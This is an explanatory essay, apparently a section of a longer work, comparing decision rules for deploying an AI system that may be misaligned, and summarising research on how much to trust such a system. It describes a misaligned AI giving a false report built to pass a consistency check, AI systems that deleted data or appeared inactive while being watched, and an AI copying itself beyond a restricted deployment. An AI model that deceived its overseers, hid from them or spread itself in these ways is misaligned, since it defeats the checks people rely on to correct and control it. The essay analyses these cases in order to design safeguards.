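*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) models a person, the principal, who must decide whether to let an AI agent make choices on her behalf. Both maximise expected utility. The model assumes that the principal is unsure what the agent believes and wants but has a probability for every possibility. Her decision depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and its reach, meaning the options it has that she lacks.

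In the model, a principal can delegate every possible decision to an agent that shares her values only if she trusts its expectations completely. That is, if she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she must come to expect the same. If the agent's values may differ from hers, her preferences must also match its preferences once she learns what it believes and wants. Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less, because the agent's knowledge or reach can make up for some misalignment.

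One example shows the trade-off between Bob's better information and his different values. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get nothing. She averages 2 by always opening it. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before choosing, but he values each outcome at either 4 more or 3 less than she does. If she delegates to him, her average payoff over the twelve equally likely cases is about 1.92, so his information doesn't quite make up for the difference in values. In another example, Bob shares Alice's values and can open two good boxes that she can't. If every available box is equally likely to come up, he averages 1.9 and she averages about 0.67, so she would gain by delegating even if he charged a fee of 1.

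The model gives some support to restricted deployment over full deployment, since restriction confines the system to particular kinds of decision. Using the model to determine how much misalignment is tolerable requires the disputed probabilities. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn whether to delegate by delegating repeatedly, but they recognise that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

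The economist Charles Jones applies expected utility to spending in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the value that US policymakers place on preventing one death, about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. How much a society should spend also depends on how far the money would reduce the risk, so Jones varies both the size of the risk and the effectiveness of spending. In most of his cases, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile, even with no value placed on future generations. However, the value of avoiding the risk is proportional to its assumed probability. If the risk is 0.01% instead of 1%, the same reasoning justifies spending $1,000 per person, and only if that would eliminate the risk.

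## Choosing by the worst case

Under maximin, the rule that Abraham Wald studied, the decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the running example, the worst outcomes are −10,000 for full deployment, −1,000 for restricted deployment and 0 for withholding, so the maximin choice is to withhold.

No other figure in the table affects this result. Maximin would still favour withholding if full deployment of an aligned system were worth a million instead of 100, or if everyone agreed that p, the probability of misalignment, was one in a billion. In the competitor variant, where a rival deploys a similar system regardless, the worst outcomes are −10,000 for deploying and −9,950 for withholding. Maximin again favours withholding, which gives up 100 if the system is aligned and reduces the loss of 10,000 by 50 if it is misaligned.

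The result can also depend on how finely the decision-maker divides the states. Suppose the decision-maker lists each thing a misaligned system might do as a separate state, and a restricted system could still cause the worst catastrophe, though in far fewer states than an unrestricted one. Full and restricted deployment then have the same worst outcome, so maximin ranks them equally. Under this rule, a precaution that makes the catastrophe less likely without ruling it out has no value.

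### Ellsberg's urn and maxmin expected utility

People often know something about the probabilities but not enough to settle on one number, and maximin ignores what they know. Daniel Ellsberg devised a thought experiment about such cases. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a bet on its color pays $100 if it wins and nothing otherwise.

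| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest chance |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Most people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more probable than black and the second implies the opposite. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, since a yellow ball pays the same on both bets in each pair. Ellsberg put such choices to leading theorists. Paul Samuelson kept to Savage's conditions, but Savage himself violated them and stood by his answers after thinking them over.

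Plain maximin cannot explain this pattern because every bet might lose, so the rule is indifferent among them. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) suggested that people in such situations act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, even though they do not expect the worst.

Maxmin expected utility accounts for the common choices. The decision-maker calculates each option's expected utility under every prior in a set C, keeps the lowest figure for each option, and chooses the option for which that figure is highest:

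value of an option = minimum, over all priors P in C, of the sum of P(state) × payoff in that state

In the urn example, the rule ranks red above black and "black or yellow" above "red or yellow", because the lowest chance of winning is higher for the first bet in each pair. The rule is the same as expected utility if C contains only one prior, and the same as maximin if C contains every possible prior.

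Gärdenfors and Sahlin's *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making* (1982) proposed a version of the rule in which the decision-maker first discards the probabilities she considers too unreliable. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989) weakened the independence axiom, part of the standard foundation for expected utility, to identify the preferences that the rule represents. If someone prefers betting on red to betting on black, the axiom requires her to keep that preference when a coin toss may replace either bet with the same third bet.

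The urn shows how this can fail when the replacement is a bet on yellow. A coin toss between black and yellow wins with probability 1/3 however many of the balls are yellow, because black and yellow balls together always make up two thirds of the urn. A coin toss between red and yellow wins with probability only 1/6 if there are no yellow balls. So although maxmin ranks red above black, it ranks the black-yellow toss above the red-yellow toss. Gilboa and Schmeidler require the preference to survive only when the replacement pays the same in every state, a condition they call certainty-independence. This permits the reversal, because a bet on yellow pays only when a yellow ball is drawn.

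They also assume uncertainty aversion: someone who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. These assumptions, along with standard conditions such as transitivity and continuity, hold exactly when a person chooses as if applying maxmin to a closed, convex set of priors. (Convex means that if 1% and 10% are in the set, so is everything between them.) As in Savage's theorem, the probabilities come from the person's choices. The set may therefore reflect caution as well as evidence, and the theorem doesn't require a developer to use the range over which experts disagree.

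In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, the law professor Daniel Farber (2022) grants that avoiding unknown probabilities may be irrational in a laboratory, where subjects know exactly what could be in the urn. But he argues that outside the laboratory, having two models with completely different implications suggests that nobody understands the situation and that the truth may match neither model, as if the urn might also contain green balls that nobody had mentioned. This seems to describe experts who put p at 0.1% and 10% because they disagree about what training does to a system's goals. The argument supports caution in general, but does not favor maxmin over other cautious rules.

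### The upper bound of the range

For the three deployment options, maxmin gives different recommendations depending on the range of p.

| Range of p | Full deployment, lowest expected utility | Restricted deployment, lowest expected utility | Withholding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 10% | −910 | −73 | 0 | Withholding |
| 0.1% to 2% | −102 | 9.4 | 0 | Restricted deployment |

The expected utility of both kinds of deployment falls as p rises, so it is lowest at the top of the range. In this example, maxmin is therefore expected utility calculated at the upper bound, and the thresholds of about 0.77% and 2.9% apply to that bound. The lower bound has no effect, so changing it from 0.1% to zero or to 9% leaves every figure in the first row unchanged.

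The argument therefore shifts from the value of p to the highest value worth taking seriously. More low estimates don't change the decision, so an optimist has to discredit the high ones, while a pessimist needs only one credible estimate above 2.9%. The uninformative audit barely helps the optimist, since a pass lowers the upper bound only from 10% to 9.9%. A pass would lower the bound enough for restricted deployment only if misaligned systems passed less than about 27% as often as aligned ones, and enough for full deployment only if they passed less than about 7% as often.

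Whoever sets the upper bound of the probability range has a great deal of power. A developer that wants to release its system benefits if the range stops at 2%, and opponents of the release benefit if it extends to 10%. Surveys do not provide a neutral bound, because the highest answers are extreme and someone must decide how many to discard. Gärdenfors and Sahlin's reliability test also leaves open how reliable a probability has to be, which is partly a judgement about how much caution is appropriate. Farber wants elected or appointed officials to decide which worst case is plausible enough to consider, so that the choice is not hidden in technical analysis. By the same reasoning, a regulator would set the upper bound instead of the developer's safety team, although a regulator may also have reasons to prefer one answer.

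Part of the difficulty is that a prior at the edge of the set determines the decision, while one just outside it has no effect. Ellsberg's own rule reduces this problem. It averages an option's expected utility at the decision-maker's best estimate with its lowest expected utility, and gives the best estimate a weight equal to her confidence in it. With a best estimate of 1% and a range that reaches 10%, the rule favors restricted deployment if her confidence is above about 79%, and withholding otherwise. Farber discusses a more general model, by Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, in which the decision-maker assigns a weight to every prior and can be averse to options that do badly under some of them. He thinks it suits cases where the uncertainty is tightly bounded, since people who cannot agree on p may be no more able to agree on the weights.

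In the competitor variant, maximin favours withholding, but maxmin favours deployment if p ranges from 0.1% to 10%, because the lowest expected utility is then −910 for deploying and −995 for withholding. Maxmin would favour withholding only if the upper bound on p exceeded two-thirds. Unlike maximin, maxmin gives weight to the gain of 100 from deploying an aligned system, and the system is probably aligned even on the most pessimistic estimate in the range.

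### Rawls's conditions for maximin

The political philosopher John Rawls used maximin in his theory of justice, in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing what position they will occupy in it. He thought maximin reasonable when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the minimum it guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. The case is strongest when all of these conditions hold to a high degree. He did not recommend maximin for decisions in general.

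The philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a principle for environmental policy on these conditions in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), adding that the threatened outcomes must be realistic. *There is no core to precaution* disagrees, arguing that no single decision rule captures precaution. In Gardiner's example, one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without any probabilities, the chance of an extra $50 hardly seems worth the risk of being shot. Gardiner thought climate change and genetically modified crops met the conditions, though the crops now look like a poor example.

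AI deployment only partly meets the condition that no reliable probabilities are available. Nobody can defend a single value of p, but the evidence in the example rules out values above 10%. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who has written on maximin and regulation, calls this bounded uncertainty and thinks it is much more common than having no probabilities at all.

Economists have long objected that maximin implies infinite risk aversion, since no gain could compensate for even a tiny chance of a worse outcome. Sunstein replies that this assumes probabilities the chooser does not have, but he concedes that the objection can succeed when the uncertainty is bounded. If everyone knew that p was between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin would still favour withholding. Full deployment has the highest expected utility throughout that range, so maxmin expected utility would favour it. To the extent that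 AI deployment involves a known range, then, the lack of precise probabilities is a better argument for maxmin expected utility than for maximin.

Milton Friedman, following Savage, denied that people ever face uncertainty to which no probabilities can be assigned, because an observer can treat them as if they assigned a probability to every event. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the behaviour of his Labradors. An observer can infer probabilities from choices, but that doesn't show that anyone has good reason to rely on them.

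Sunstein points out that requiring there to be little to gain from taking the risk could make the argument trivial. If avoiding a possible catastrophe means giving up almost nothing, people should avoid it, and they hardly need a special rule to reach that conclusion. Regulatory disputes usually arise because precautions are expensive. He thinks that eliminating the worst cases for AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

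How much harm withholding a system does depends on the system and on who is affected. If customers already have a slightly weaker model, they may lose little by waiting. If the new model would speed up the development of a drug, some patients could die because of the delay. A developer that needs the revenue to survive also cares about releasing the system, while people who will never use it may not.

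In the example, whether the benefit of at most 100 matters depends on p as well as on the size of the possible loss, 10,000. At p = 0.1%, misalignment contributes an expected loss of 10 and alignment an expected gain of almost 100. Full deployment is better than withholding on average until p reaches about 1%. Someone who dismisses the benefit as too small to matter is therefore assuming that p is not far below 1%, but under the first condition nobody can make that kind of judgement. This seems the weakest point in the case for applying maximin to AI, unless the benefit is negligible.

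**Unacceptable alternatives.** If a loss of 10,000 means mass deaths, full deployment plainly meets this condition. Restricted deployment may not, because society might recover from a loss of 1,000. In that case, Rawls's conditions would be a reason to reject full deployment, but another rule would have to decide between restricted deployment and withholding. In the competitor variant, the condition doesn't support withholding, because its worst outcome, −9,950, is hardly more acceptable than −10,000.

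**Realistic outcomes.** Without Gardiner's extra requirement that outcomes be realistic, a critic could invent a disaster for any option, including a pandemic that only the withheld system could have stopped. Hopster notes that other philosophers have similar requirements, including one who speaks of an "anti-paranoia requirement". A misaligned system that deceives its auditors seems realistic enough to pass, but the requirement brings back a rough judgement of probability.

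Sunstein defends a limited form of maximin. He thinks a regulator should consider how much worse one option's worst outcome is than the other's, and how much the safer option gives up. For example, a new technology might gain $2 billion a year or lose $10 million. Maximin would require a ban, but Sunstein would not ban the technology if a $10 million loss is not serious. He thinks maximin makes sense when the worst case is far worse and the forgone gains are modest. The regulator must estimate how much worse one outcome is than another, but not how probable either is.

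In the example, withholding avoids a possible loss of 10,000 and gives up a possible gain of 100, which is close to the kind of case he has in mind. In the competitor variant, withholding avoids a possible loss of 50 and gives up a possible gain of 100, so his test favours deploying, while unqualified maximin does not.

Sunstein also worries about the total cost of applying maximin to many hazards. A society might face a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious dangers, each with a probability of up to 90%. If it spent what maximin requires on even a few of the catastrophes, it could have nothing left for the rest. An AI regulator with a small staff could face this problem if it treated every new model as a possible catastrophe. Sunstein concludes that no simple rule settles the hardest cases, but that strong protective measures are reasonable when a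 catastrophe is a genuine possibility and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

### Maximin in AI regulation

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Lawfare, 2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson argues that when a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify, policymakers can do best by following maximin, which means choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. He is responding to Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold that governments should not restrict freedom because of disputed beliefs about AI risk. He argues that their principle would invalidate a large share of existing law, and that policymakers already act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. Since most AI experts see a substantial risk, he favours regulating now over waiting for better estimates. He supported SB 1047, a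 California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, as a small step towards such regulation.

Tokson's reply to the demand for precise numbers is persuasive, but maximin does not support a law that imposes basic safety requirements. A catastrophe would still be possible under the law, so the worst outcome would be the same with or without it. The reason to want the law is that it might make the catastrophe less likely, and maximin does not take likelihood into account. Tokson also accepts that regulation could be unjustified if the benefits it impedes probably outweigh the harms, a comparison that also depends on likelihood.

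Maxmin expected utility fits his argument better. If a safety requirement lowered the top of the range for p from 10% to 2%, the lowest expected utility of restricted deployment would rise from −73 to 9.4, and the rule would favour that option.

Tokson also denies that estimates of extinction risk are arbitrary. He divides the risk into the development of AI more capable than humans, the failure to align it, and the extinction of a species displaced by something more capable. An estimator can use precedents to assign each a probability, then multiply the three. For misalignment, he mentions a system trained to sort data quickly that deleted the data instead, and another that learned to appear inactive when researchers were examining it. For extinction, he notes that other species have been dying out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate Earth's ecosystems.

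These precedents show that each step can happen. They don't reliably show how often, because Tokson selects cases where something went wrong and does not count comparable cases where nothing did. Better estimates would also weaken his argument for maximin, which depends on the lack of reliable probabilities. The precedents could still help show that the threat is realistic, and maxmin requires little beyond that and a defensible upper bound.

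Farber considers maximin "a blunt tool", especially when precaution is expensive. He wrote about the 2003 guidance from the White House's budget office on assessing the costs and benefits of regulations. When agencies could not estimate probabilities, the office told them to present several scenarios, but not how to construct or use them. Farber proposes adding a framework based on the rules for environmental impact statements, with specific references to newer techniques. Agencies would choose a technique and explain why. He sees particular promise in a form of the Hurwicz rule, which averages the best and worst expected utilities.

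He also recommends robust decision making, a RAND method for finding policies that perform acceptably in many possible futures. Analysts run a model under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, identify the conditions in which a policy fails, redesign the policy to handle them, and run the model again. For an AI release, they could vary p, the size of the loss, and how well the restrictions work.

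In the example, they would find that restricted deployment fails at the higher values of p, and might then look for tighter restrictions. If these reduced the loss from 1,000 to 250 without reducing the benefit, restricted deployment would have an expected utility of 2 even at p = 10%, and maxmin would select it when applied to the whole disputed range. Improving an option may therefore be easier than agreeing on a probability. However, the method does not determine which of the remaining failures are tolerable, and its results are only as reliable as the model's description of what a misaligned system could do.

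### Risk attitude instead of missing probabilities

Maxmin recommends caution because p is uncertain. If the evidence established a single value for p, maxmin would give the same answer as expected utility. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2019) argues that a person may reasonably be cautious even when the probabilities are known. She thinks expected utility accounts for values and probabilities but leaves out how a person trades a good chance of something acceptable against a small chance of something much better.

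Her rule, risk-weighted expected utility, represents this attitude with a function r. For an option with two possible outcomes, the calculation is:

value = worse payoff + r(probability of the better payoff) × (better payoff − worse payoff)

With more outcomes, the decision-maker starts with the utility of the worst one and adds each successive increase in utility, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², each improvement gets less weight than its probability, so bad outcomes have more influence.

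One of her examples is a choice between music school and law school. Success as a musician is worth 10, with a probability of 10%. Success as a lawyer is worth 1, with a probability of 99%. Failure at either is worth 0. Expected utility favours music, by 1 to 0.99. With r(x) = x², music is worth 0.1 and law about 0.98.

For the AI system, suppose that everyone agrees that p is 0.5%. The probability of alignment is 0.995, and its square is about 0.990.

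| Rule at p = 0.5% | Full deployment | Restricted deployment | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 49.5 | 24.9 | 0 |
| Risk-weighted, r(x) = x² | −0.75 | 19.7 | 0 |

When the probability of misalignment, p, is 0.5%, expected utility favours full deployment, while Buchak's rule favours restricted deployment. Squaring the probability of alignment raises the weight on misalignment from 0.5% to about 1%, which roughly halves the thresholds. Under Buchak's rule, full deployment requires p to be below about 0.39%, and restricted deployment requires it to be below about 1.5%.

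Good outcomes still count under this rule. If full deployment of an aligned system were worth a little over 120 instead of 100, it would be the best option again. If p could be as high as 10%, maxmin would rank full deployment above withholding only if the benefit exceeded about 1,111, and under maximin no benefit would be large enough. Buchak presents her approach as an alternative to a strong precautionary principle partly because it takes the downsides of precautions into account.

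She thinks that many attitudes to risk are reasonable, but that someone deciding for other people without knowing their attitudes should assume the most cautious one a reasonable person could hold. She applies this to climate policy, where future people will bear the consequences, and concludes that society should accept costly limits even if the risk of disaster is fairly small. A regulator could reason the same way about people who never agreed to the risk of an AI release. The argument is weaker for investors who knowingly accept a financial risk, but a catastrophe caused by a developer would affect more people than its investors.

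It is hard to say how cautious a reasonable person can be. Buchak gives examples of excessive caution, such as refusing to study music despite a 98% chance of success, but derives no precise limit. At p = 0.5%, r(x) = x² favours restricted deployment, while r(x) = x¹⁰ favours withholding. A dispute over r could be as hard to settle as one over the upper bound of p.

In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak argues that aversion to risk is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than aversion to unknown probabilities. One way to test this is to imagine an audit that establishes p at exactly 0.5%. Anyone who would still refuse full deployment, given the payoffs in the example, cannot be refusing because the probability is unknown. Buchak's claim is plausible for catastrophic losses, which are no less serious when their probability is known. But her rule,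 like expected utility, needs a probability, so it cannot be used on its own while p is disputed.

A regulator could combine the two kinds of caution by applying Buchak's rule at the top of the range. If the range ends at 2%, maxmin expected utility favours restricted deployment, but with r(x) = x² the value of restricted deployment falls from 9.4 to about −11, and withholding is best. This may count the same worry twice if the regulator already set the upper bound high to be safe.

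## Weighing the best case against the worst

Maximin and maxmin expected utility consider only how badly an option can turn out. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that also counts how well it can turn out. The decision-maker gives the worst case a weight w between 0 and 1, and the best case gets the rest:

value of an option = w × worst payoff + (1 − w) × best payoff

With w = 1 this is maximin, and with w = 0 only the best case counts. (Some works put the weight on the best case instead, which reverses the meaning of a high value.)

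In the running example, full deployment is worth 100 − 10,100w, restricted deployment 30 − 1,030w and withholding 0, which are the expected utility formulas with w in place of p. Full deployment is best only if w is below 0.0077, and withholding is best if w is above 0.029. Someone who sets w at 0.1 and thinks of herself as an optimist would still withhold the system. This version of the rule also does not use the evidence that p is no higher than 10%.

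The form of the rule that Farber singled out uses that evidence. It puts weight w on an option's lowest expected utility across the set of priors and weight 1 − w on its highest.

| Option | Highest (p = 0.1%) | Lowest (p = 10%) | Value at w = 0.05 | Value at w = 0.2 | Value at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full deployment | 89.9 | −910 | 39.9 | −110 | −410 |
| Restricted deployment | 29.0 | −73 | 23.9 | 8.6 | −22 |
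| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full deployment is best if w is below 0.068, restricted deployment is best between 0.068 and 0.284, and withholding is best above 0.284. In the competitor variant, deploying has both the higher best figure (89.9 against −9.95) and the higher worst figure, so it is best for any w.

### Choosing a weight instead of a probability

A developer who defends w = 0.1 is only describing how cautious it wants to be, whereas defending p = 1% means making a factual claim about its system, and the evidence does not support any such claim. A regulator could also publicly set a single value of w for all systems before knowing which ones it would apply to, which would make it harder to adjust the number to get a particular decision.

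But in the example, choosing w amounts to choosing p. The expected utility of each kind of deployment falls in a straight line as p rises, so a weighted average of its values at the two ends of the range is simply its expected utility somewhere in between:

p implied by the weight = 0.1% + 9.9% × w

A weight of 0.068 implies a p of 0.77%, and a weight of 0.284 implies 2.9%. When the decision-maker averaged two experts' estimates, the decision changed at these same weights on the pessimistic expert. Anyone who thinks p = 1% is arbitrary can object just as well to w = 0.09, which has the same effect.

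The implied probability also depends on the range. If the set of priors stops at 10%, w = 0.2 implies a p of about 2.1% and favours restricted deployment. If the set extends to 20%, the same weight implies 4.1% and favours withholding. A regulator that used the same w in every case would still have to choose the range for each one.

The result can also depend on how the decision-maker describes the payoffs. Suppose she treats the 100 from full deployment of an aligned system as the normal state of affairs. Withholding an aligned system then counts as a loss of 100 and restricting it as a loss of 70, while the payoffs for a misaligned system stay the same. With w = 0.25, restricted deployment was worth 3.5 and beat withholding. Under the new description, it is worth −93.9 and withholding is worth −92.5, so withholding wins even though the consequences of each choice have not changed. Withholding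 now does worst when p is low, while deployment does worst when p is high, so the rule no longer evaluates the options at a common p. Expected utility avoids this problem because the new description lowers every option by the same amount at any given p.

The weight therefore seems easier to justify than a probability only if it is set as a policy for many decisions and fixed in advance, along with a method for setting the range and the baseline. For a single deployment, the weight plays the same role as p, and no evidence constrains it.

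### A false report that matches the known totals

Economists have applied the Hurwicz rule to delegation, where a designer chooses how much influence to give a possibly misaligned AI over a decision. A medical example in Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* (2025) shows what can go wrong. A risky treatment works for 40% of patients and fails for the rest. A success is worth 1, a failure is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The designer knows the 40% figure but not which patients would benefit.

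The designer gives the AI an attribute that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how the attribute relates to the success of the treatment. She then treats a group if, according to the AI's report, at least half of its members would benefit.

In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who would benefit, and the AI reports this. The designer treats them and gets an average payoff of 0.4 across all patients. In the worst case, the same patients would benefit, but the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group would and that two-thirds of the larger group would. The designer treats the larger group, the treatment fails for all of them, and the average payoff is −0.6.

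Checking the report against the known success rate does not expose the lie. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the false report implies the same overall rate as the true one. The total constrains the average across the two groups but not how the successes divide between them, so an AI that knows the total can choose a false report that fits. Aligned and misaligned systems both pass this check every time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.

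Trusting the report is worth 0.4(1 − w) − 0.6w, or 0.4 − w, where w is the weight on the worst case. Ignoring the AI and treating nobody is worth 0. If these are the only choices, ignoring the AI is worth more when w is above 0.4.

The designer can also choose an attribute that singles out slightly less than 20% of the patients. A misaligned AI could get this small group treated when none of its members would benefit. It could not do the same with the remaining patients, because it would have to report that at least half of them would benefit. They make up more than 80% of the total, so that report would put the overall rate above 40%. The check now limits the worst case to about −0.2, while the best case is about 0.2. This design beats full trust when w is above one-third and beats distrust when w is below one-half.

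### Limiting what the AI decides and what it knows

The June 2026 revision of *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) gives the designer two controls in place of the report she asked for in the earlier version. She fixes the share of each group that will receive treatment, and the AI picks the patients. She also limits what the AI's information can reveal about who would benefit.

The designer can solve part of the problem in the 40/60 example by fixing the treatment rate at 40%. A misaligned AI can still choose the wrong patients, but it can no longer have 60% of patients treated. The worst case improves from −0.6 to −0.4, and relying on the AI beats distrust until w reaches 0.5. A hospital can enforce such a rate by counting treatments, even if it cannot judge whether each one was appropriate.

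The limit on information is a lower and an upper bound on the share of patients who would benefit, among those who look identical to the AI. When the bounds are 0 and 1, the AI's inputs may be enough to identify exactly who would benefit, but they provide no information about this when both bounds equal the group's average.

The designer does not know how the inputs relate to the treatment's success. She considers every joint distribution of groups, inputs and outcomes that matches the known group sizes and success rates and satisfies the bounds, without assigning probabilities to these distributions. Her worst-case payoff is what she gets under the most harmful distribution when the AI knows the distribution and wants to do harm. Her best-case payoff is what she gets under the most favourable distribution when the AI wants to help.

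Every setting of the controls produces a best-case payoff and a worst-case payoff. The frontier consists of the pairs where the designer cannot raise one payoff without lowering the other. It runs from distrust, where the AI has no influence and the two payoffs are equal, to reliance, where an aligned AI has the most room to help. With unrestricted inputs, the frontier is a straight line, and raising the best-case payoff by one unit lowers the worst-case payoff by one unit. Changing the treatment rates moves the designer along this line but cannot improve the tradeoff. She should rely on the AI fully if w, the weight on the worst case, is below one-half and not at all if it is above.

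Limits on the inputs can improve the exchange. Fudenberg and Liang illustrate this with a group in which 4/9 of patients would benefit and a designer who sets w at 5/8.

| Choice | Share treated | Best case | Worst case | Value at w = 5/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the AI, unrestricted inputs | 4/9 | 4/9 | −4/9 | −1/9 |
| Distrust the AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rely on the AI, lower bound of 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/18 | 1/36 |

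With the lower bound in place, at least a third of any patients the AI selects would benefit. A misaligned AI that selects a sixth of the group can therefore cause an average loss of at most 1/6 × (2/3 − 1/3), or 1/18. An aligned AI may still be able to find a sixth of the group who would all benefit. It could not find a larger share, since at least a third of the remaining patients must benefit too. The bound reduces the best case by more than half and the worst case by seven-eighths.

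The best limits on the AI's inputs are one-sided. In a group where most patients would not benefit from treatment, the designer should allow inputs that identify clear beneficiaries but may need to exclude inputs that identify patients the treatment would certainly fail to help. Where most patients would benefit, the default is to treat everyone and the AI is useful for finding exceptions, so the limits are reversed.

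How much caution rules out the AI depends on the group. The formulas in the paper give these ranges for its three illustrative age groups:

| Age group | Share who would benefit | Unrestricted inputs | Limited inputs | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | w below 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.90 | above 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | w below 0.35 | 0.35 to 0.71 | above 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | w below 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.56 | above 0.56 |

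As the designer becomes more tolerant of loss, she delegates the youngest group to the AI first and the oldest last. She delegates a group sooner the closer its success rate is to one-half, the rate at which treatment breaks even. The share of selected patients she can guarantee will benefit cannot exceed the group's average success rate. That share is close to four-ninths in the youngest group, which nearly breaks even, and at most one-tenth in the oldest. Without limits on the inputs, she would stop relying on the AI in all three groups once w passed 0.5.

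Fudenberg and Liang note in the 2025 version that w can also be read as the probability that the AI is misaligned. The 2026 model leaves inputs unrestricted in every group when w is below 0.25, so on that reading nobody in the disputed range, where p is at most 10%, would restrict them. The case for restriction then depends on additional caution or on failures doing more harm than successes do good. The 2026 paper covers unequal payoffs in an extension. If a failure does 99 times as much harm as a success does good, treatment is worthwhile only for patients with at least a 99% chance of benefiting.

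The probability reading is also questionable because the worst case assumes both a misaligned AI and unfavourable facts about the inputs, while the best case assumes both an aligned AI and favourable facts. Even an aligned AI would add nothing if its inputs were useless. Fudenberg and Liang suggest that future work separate uncertainty about alignment from uncertainty about the inputs.

### Advice from an AI that may be misaligned

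Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, treat the weight as a probability from the outset. An adviser, such as an AI, has information about the state of the world that the user lacks. With a known probability it is aligned and reports truthfully. Otherwise it can report anything, and the user prepares for whatever reports would hurt her most. With p as the probability of misalignment:

value of a way of using advice = (1 − p) × average payoff with truthful reports + p × lowest average payoff under any reporting strategy

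The best way to use the advice is to set a "trust region". The user takes reports inside the region at face value and treats a report outside it as if it were at the boundary. In the paper's medical example, an AI reports the probability that a patient is sick, and a doctor combines the report with her own judgement before ordering more tests. If she always took extreme reports at face value, a misaligned AI could use them to push her furthest from the right decision. Replacing them with milder ones limits the damage but also loses some useful information when the AI is aligned.

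Their formula for a simple case gives the regions below. It assumes that testing a sick patient is worth as much as not testing a healthy one, and that the doctor's and the AI's own estimates are each spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

| Probability that the AI is misaligned | Reports the doctor takes at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | None |
| 25% | 36% to 64% |
| 10% | 24% to 76% |
| 1% | 8% to 92% |
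| 0.1% | 3% to 97% |

The dispute over p, the probability of misalignment, matters here too. If the AI reports a 95% chance that the patient is sick, a doctor who puts p at 0.1% accepts the figure, while one who puts it at 10% treats the chance as 76%. If acting correctly matters more for a sick patient than for a healthy one, the region of trusted reports shifts upwards, so the doctor trusts high reports more and low reports less.

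With two possible states, advice is worthless unless the adviser is more likely than not to be aligned. Otherwise a misaligned adviser can send enough misleading reports to cancel out the information in truthful ones. With N states, the required probability of alignment can fall as low as 1/N. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) describes a game that shows why. A prize lies behind one of N doors, and an oracle knows which. A player who guesses wins with probability 1/N, while one who follows the oracle wins whenever it is friendly. With ten doors, an oracle that is 11% likely to be friendly is therefore worth following. But a hostile oracle can only deny the player a prize she would probably have missed anyway, whereas bad advice about deploying an AI system could leave the deployer far worse off than no advice.

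Dworczak and Smolin also consider a user who has no information of her own and only two possible actions. She should generally follow all of the advice or none of it. Let G be the expected gain from acting only when action is right, and L the expected loss from acting only when it is wrong. If the AI is misaligned with probability p, following its advice is worth (1 − p)G − pL. If L is larger than G, the user would not act without advice and would get 0, so she should follow it only if p is below G/(G + L). If L is 99 times G, p must be below 1%. That threshold falls inside the disputed range, so she needs a better estimate of p to apply the rule.

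### When a small deployment can cause the whole loss

In both models, limiting an AI's influence can be better than either trusting it fully or refusing to use it. In the treatment model, though, the possible harm shrinks with the AI's scope. An AI that selects a sixth of the patients can harm at most a sixth of them, and no patient can lose more than 1. Releasing a system to a fraction of its users also relies on harm shrinking with scope, and the running example makes a similar assumption in which restriction cuts the loss from 10,000 to 1,000.

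Some of the losses people fear from AI might not shrink in this way. If a system with only a few customers could copy itself to other computers, it might eventually do as much harm as one released to everybody. Restricted deployment would then gain 30 if the system were aligned and lose 10,000 if it were misaligned, so full deployment would dominate it. The decision-maker would then choose between full deployment and withholding, and under the Hurwicz rule for sets of priors she would withhold if w were above 0.09.

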